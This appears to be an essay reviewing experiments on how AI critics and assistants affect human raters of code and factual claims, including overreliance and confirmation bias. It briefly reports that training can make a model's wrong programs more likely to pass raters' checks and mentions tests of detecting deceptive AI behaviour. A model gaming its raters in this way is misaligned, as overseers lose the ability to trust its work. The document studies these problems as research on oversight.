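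Flaws in model-written code can also be hard to spot because the code looks right. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that a person's mistakes often have causes that another programmer can spot by thinking differently, whereas a language model writes what is most probable and so produces code that looks plausible even when it is wrong. Spinellis's argument is not an experimental result, but some measurements fit it. Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer found a smaller share of known issues in code written by Codex than in code written by people. Wen and colleagues showed that training a model can make its wrong programs more likely to pass raters' checks.

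Running the code may not expose such flaws either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

### What changes when critics get better?

Suppose the critic in the invented example improves until it flags 95% of flawed answers and only 5% of sound ones. A rater who defers to it makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 answers at any base rate, because the critic is wrong about 5% of both kinds. At a 10% base rate, 68% of its flags are right, up from 23%. The critic now makes fewer errors than the unaided rater on both flawed and sound answers, so deferring to it now reduces mistakes at every base rate.

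Deferring to a better critic therefore does less harm on average, but the mistakes that remain are harder for the rater to catch. When 10% of answers are flawed, the weaker critic is wrong on 290 answers, so a rater who checks its verdicts will often find a mistake. The stronger critic is wrong on 50, and a rater who has found it right nineteen times out of twenty has little reason to look closely at the next answer.

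Those mistakes are probably also harder to recognise. In a talk about her and her colleagues' work, Trębacz recalled that several times a comment on her own code had seemed wrong, and she saw that the reviewer was right only after studying it closely for an hour. She also said that even very experienced engineers, hired to evaluate the comments, found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. A rater with twenty minutes and no knowledge of the project is in a worse position than she was to overrule a strong critic, whether the critic is right or wrong.

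People can still add something. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* estimates that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of its bugs, ten points more than the model alone. However, this figure simply adds the bugs that people had caught before acceptance, which made up half of the set, to the model's 64.2% of the other half:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821.

The people in this calculation reviewed the code separately. If they had started from the model's comments and searched less, as the developers in Tufano's study may have done, the combined figure would be lower.

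Raters would have made some of a strong critic's remaining mistakes even without the critic. Following the critic on those answers is not overreliance, but the wrong verdicts still go into the training data, and warning raters not to trust the critic would not remove them.

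## What do experiments with paid raters outside programming add?

The form of an AI's help can determine whether raters follow its mistakes. In a large fact-checking experiment, raters who saw an AI's verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, while raters who saw only the evidence it had collected did not. Like raters of code, and unlike most developers, people in such experiments are paid to judge answers they will never use. But most of them are not specialists, and a factual claim, unlike code, can't be run to see whether it fails.

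### Ten conditions for fact-checkers

For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 1,918 sentences from answers that the chatbot Gemini had given to real users. Raters from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, judged whether each sentence was accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already supplied the correct labels.

The raters' assistant was a version of Gemini that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied useful quotations, explained how they related to each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. The assistant was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters without help.

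People did better than the assistant only where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. The main comparison uses these harder sentences. Ten separate groups of about 72 raters each saw different parts of the assistant's output or none of it. The table gives individual raters' accuracy in five of the groups.

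| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing cases, each with a verdict | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

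The paper doesn't state the 45% in its text, but it follows from the other figures:

(0.698 − 0.605 × 0.86) / 0.395 ≈ 0.45.

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict together therefore raised their accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong. Adding a confidence score gave a similar pattern. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also lowered accuracy where the AI was wrong. A verdict alone had no statistically significant effect on accuracy for those sentences, though it may have lowered it somewhat.

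A critic's comment resembles the most harmful display because it claims the code has a fault and argues for that claim. Warnings may not be enough to protect raters. Jain and colleagues told their raters in several places that the assistant could be wrong, but those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still followed many of its mistakes. CriticGPT's raters did remove many bad comments, but they could run the code.

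Showing raters quotations without the AI's conclusion helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. This doesn't prove that people can resist bad evidence, because the researchers classified each case by whether the AI's conclusion was right. The AI may sometimes have drawn the wrong conclusion from a good source, in which case hiding the conclusion removed the only misleading part.

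The results also combine two kinds of mistake. If the AI called a false sentence accurate, a rater who believed it made the same error as one who trusts flawed code because a critic reported no problems. If the AI called a true sentence inaccurate, a rater who believed it accepted something like a false alarm. The averages do not show which kind of mistake raters were more likely to accept.

Showing raters only quotations and hiding the AI's verdict did not always lead to the highest accuracy. On sentences where the AI was more confident, raters were more accurate with some of the fuller displays. A laboratory that sends raters only the cases its critic is unsure about therefore has more reason to hide the critic's verdict than one that sends them every case.

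The two opposing cases neither misled raters nor helped them. Raters may have ignored the cases because they had twice as much text to read as in the next longest display, and because the assistant wasn't trained to argue for both sides. Every form of help made raters slower. Search results alone took the most time and brought no significant gain, which suggests that the useful part was selecting the quotations.

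In a further test, raters who got at least 80% of their answers right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. With this bonus, unaided raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but the harm from seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts did not fall significantly. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a higher bonus did reduce overreliance. Extra effort may have helped more in the mazes because a wrong path is easier to recognise than a wrong reading of several web pages.

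### When raters get better at the task

Jain and colleagues later repeated four of the conditions with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the 280 hard sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and raters who saw the full output, including verdicts and confidence scores, were right only 70.0% of the time.

That 70.0% is about what less practised raters had scored with nearly the same display. Raters without help had improved, while those with the full output did little better than before. Practice may have taught people to find facts that the assistant had previously found for them, so that its main remaining effect came from its mistakes. However, the researchers compared averages for the pool, so part of the improvement could have come from weaker raters dropping out rather than from learning.

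Practice also makes the paper's best result harder to interpret. The team accepted the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of raters elsewhere. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 89.3% when the raters had no help and 91.3% when they saw quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But some of the raters who saw quotations had already practised in earlier rounds. In the later wave, where both groups had practised, accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations.

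People who rate code for a living may do similar tasks for months and get better at them. An experiment on their first day with a critic could therefore overstate its later benefit, unless the critic also improves. A critic that stays the same could also become harmful as the raters improve, and a laboratory would notice only if it kept measuring how well raters did without help.

### Is it enough to put evidence beside the verdict?

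A laboratory might prefer to keep the critic's verdict and attach the evidence for it. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested a similar setup with 208 paid participants, who each assessed eight claims. All participants saw an AI's verdict and its stated certainty, and could click to see the two documents it had used. Two of the three groups also saw a plain-language explanation.

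Participants chose to use the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The explanations did not significantly change either figure, but fewer people opened all the evidence when they had one. The share was 83% without an explanation, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some people evidently relied on the explanation instead of opening all its sources.

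The experiment can't show how many mistakes the documents prevented, because every group could open them and no group worked without the AI. Participants who doubted a verdict could also choose to "do more research", whereas a rater usually has to decide. Still, if a critic supplies both a persuasive paragraph and a test, some raters may read the paragraph and never run the test.

Offering people several answers also avoids pressing a single verdict on them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed paid raters the two answers that GPT-5-mini considered most likely, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the model was unsure, the raters' majority vote was right 38.3% of the time with this help and 28.4% without it. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's main answer was right and by 5.3 points where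 it was wrong, though the smaller rise could have been due to chance.

Xu and colleagues treat this contrast as evidence of overreliance. If overreliance means doing worse with help than alone, the evidence is weak, because on average raters did not do worse. The questions were so hard that unaided raters answered few correctly, so their accuracy had little room to fall. In the study by Shi and colleagues, where raters also saw candidate answers from a model, they did lose accuracy on items the model got wrong.

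Raters also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. A critic that lists its comments in order of confidence could have the same effect, because a convincing false alarm at the top could distract raters from the real flaw listed below it.

Xu and colleagues also had the model divide questions into smaller ones and ask people about the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories but did not improve detection of deceptive behavior by an AI. The model's smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Raters who answer only a critic's questions about a program could likewise miss a security flaw that the critic never asks about.

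*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a more favorable result from law. It studied people who checked the legal requirements for default judgments, in which a court rules against a party that has not responded to a case. It counted overreliance only where assisted people followed a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unassisted people had judged correctly. Assisted people caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its wrong advice. They also did better than the AI alone on most requirements. Checking a fixed list of requirements may be easier than judging an open-ended argument.

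### Why did research make people more confident in wrong answers?

Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the result.

On exam-style factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and accuracy was highest among those who sent none. This may be because people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. The pattern doesn't prove this, since difficult questions could have caused both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories, which people had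 no time to read in full and so could not answer from what they already knew.

Simple deference can produce a gain without anyone catching a mistake in the model's argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right on 70% of questions of every kind. The person answers the first group and accepts the model's word on the others, which gives

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79.

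Together, the person and the model are right 79% of the time, nine points more than the model alone. This advantage disappears if a later model knows everything the person knows. Similarly, a rater who judges familiar flaws and trusts a critic about unfamiliar libraries may do better than either alone, yet be unable to catch the critic's false comments about those libraries.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment in which they expected this strategy to be of little use. They gave 192 Prolific participants questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants' own first guesses were right only 55% of the time. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who could question it freely were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than if they had accepted its direct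 answers.

A second group first read the model's arguments for both answers, and reached 73%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, adds that these arguments made people more accurate where the model's direct answer was wrong. This exploratory finding differs from the fact-checking result, where opposing cases made no difference. One possible reason is that participants in this experiment could also question the model about the arguments after reading them.

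The extended version also describes how people reached the correct answer when the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of 72 such conversations, the model switched to supporting the correct answer. In 40, people found contradictions in what the model told them, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both. A model that is consistently wrong would give people fewer of these signs of error.

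In the main study, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

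The freelancers were right 74% of the time without the research questions and 73% with them. Neither group did better than someone who always accepted the AI's answer. In the first of two rounds, those with the research questions did slightly worse. Legal, medical and language experts later examined the six questions for each of the AI's wrong answers, and considered only 39% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

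Reading the AI's answer made people more confident in it, and researching it themselves made them more confident still, even when it was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so they did learn something. But many seem to have treated finding no contradiction as support. One person, who had found nothing against a wrong answer, wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

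The same thing can happen when a rater runs code. If a critic reports no flaw and the program then passes two easy tests, the rater may feel that three separate checks agree. But passing a test is evidence for the program only to the extent that a flawed version would be likely to fail it. The two easy "/safedir" tests, for example, would give the same result with or without the security flaw.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the habit of favoring information that fits what one already believes. Some of it could instead come from ordinary web pages, which may also mislead beginners on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. If so, people who had never seen its answers might have become more confident in the same mistakes. Ten other people who did the research without AI were right 73% of the time, but that average does not show how they did on those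 questions.

Of the ten people in this group, two scored higher than all 106 freelancers who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored below nearly all of them. The group is too small to establish that the AI held back the best researchers.

Higher pay again made little visible difference. The freelancers earned $17.50 per question, and those in the second round could earn another $15 for nearly every correct answer. They too became more confident in the AI's wrong answers after doing research.

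### What would evidence alone mean for code?

A code critic could supply only an input that breaks the program, without a verdict. For the "/safedir" function, that input could be the path "/safedir-private/keys.txt". The rater would run the function on it and see the result.

This is stronger evidence than a quotation from a web page, but both leave something for a person to judge:

| | Quotation about a fact | Failing test for a program |
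|---|---|---|
| What a computer can confirm | The words appear on the page | The program gives this output for this input |
| What a person has to judge | Whether the source is reliable and relevant | Whether the task allows this input and requires a different output |
| What remains unchecked | Other claims in the answer | Other inputs |

A failing test consists of an input and the output the critic expects. Running the program shows what it does, but the expected output is still the critic's claim. Jin and Chen found that models sometimes justified rejecting correct code with requirements the task had never stated. A critic could turn such a requirement into a test, and a correct program would fail it. A rater might find that failure more convincing than a written comment.

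A failing test is also less neutral than the quotations in the fact-checking experiment, which could support either answer, because the critic has already labeled the test as failed. A closer equivalent would show the rater several inputs and the program's actual outputs without marking any of them as wrong. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) describes a roughly similar system, which runs several candidate database queries on a small example chosen to make their results differ and asks people which result is correct. The researchers recruited 11 non-programmers to label queries this way, without reading any code.

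A small experiment with programmers suggests that such help can work. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), 15 engineers, researchers and PhD students had to find the correct program, if there was one, among five that an AI had suggested. They succeeded 40% of the time with no tests from the assistant. In another condition, they first decided whether a correct program should pass each of two AI-written tests, and the assistant removed the programs that didn't match their answers. They then succeeded 84% of the time and reported less mental effort.

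Part of that gain came from the shorter list, since people who judged the tests correctly had only three or four programs left to examine. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of seeing evidence. It also included a task for which both of the AI's tests specified the wrong result, for instance that a string with a capital letter would count as all lowercase. Everyone who had to accept or reject these tests rejected them.

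People had more trouble when they had to supply the expected output. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0, but half of the participants who had to work it out answered 3. Everyone who saw a test that already gave 0 as the expected output agreed with it. The paper warns that people might not have noticed the error if the AI had filled in 3. Hiding the expected output would prevent a critic from suggesting a wrong one, but it would leave raters to make their own mistakes on unusual inputs, which often expose flaws.

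*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested an editor that made code easier to check without assessing whether it was correct. The editor displayed the values each line produced as the program ran. Eight people used this display, and nine had to run the code and print any values they wanted to see. On two tasks with AI-written suggestions, participants failed to establish whether the code was correct in six cases, all in the group without the display. With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant.

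In three of the failures, people accepted wrong code. The task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. One person never ran the program. The other two ran a single suggestion on the example provided and didn't notice that the example contained a tie. One of these two had relied on a comment in the code that wrongly stated that it settled ties alphabetically. The values on the screen would have shown which pair the program chose. A critic's written comment can mislead raters as that code comment did.

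Working reviewers seem to want this kind of evidence. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55.2% of respondents said reasoning through critical cases themselves was enough evidence to approve an AI's change, compared with 28.5% for a person's change. For AI-written code, they relied less on test coverage as proof and gave more priority to inspecting the tests and running the code themselves. These are stated preferences, and reviewers in a hurry may check less.

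None of these programming experiments compared showing people a critic's written verdict with showing them only a failing input. A direct test would give raters the same programs with either a full critique, only the critic's inputs and the resulting outputs, or no help. It would need to include correct programs and misleading tests as well as real flaws, because trusting the critic would look safe if every failure shown were genuine.

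Even if evidence alone worked as well for code as quotations did for new fact-checkers, it would cover only some flaws. Duplicated code and misleading documentation, which were common among the flaws in Tufano's experiment, don't produce wrong output. Some security weaknesses appear only under conditions that a rater can't easily recreate. A critic that has missed a flaw also has no failing input to show. It could list the inputs it tried, so that a rater could see whether it tested only ordinary paths. But a long list of successes might also persuade the rater to stop looking.
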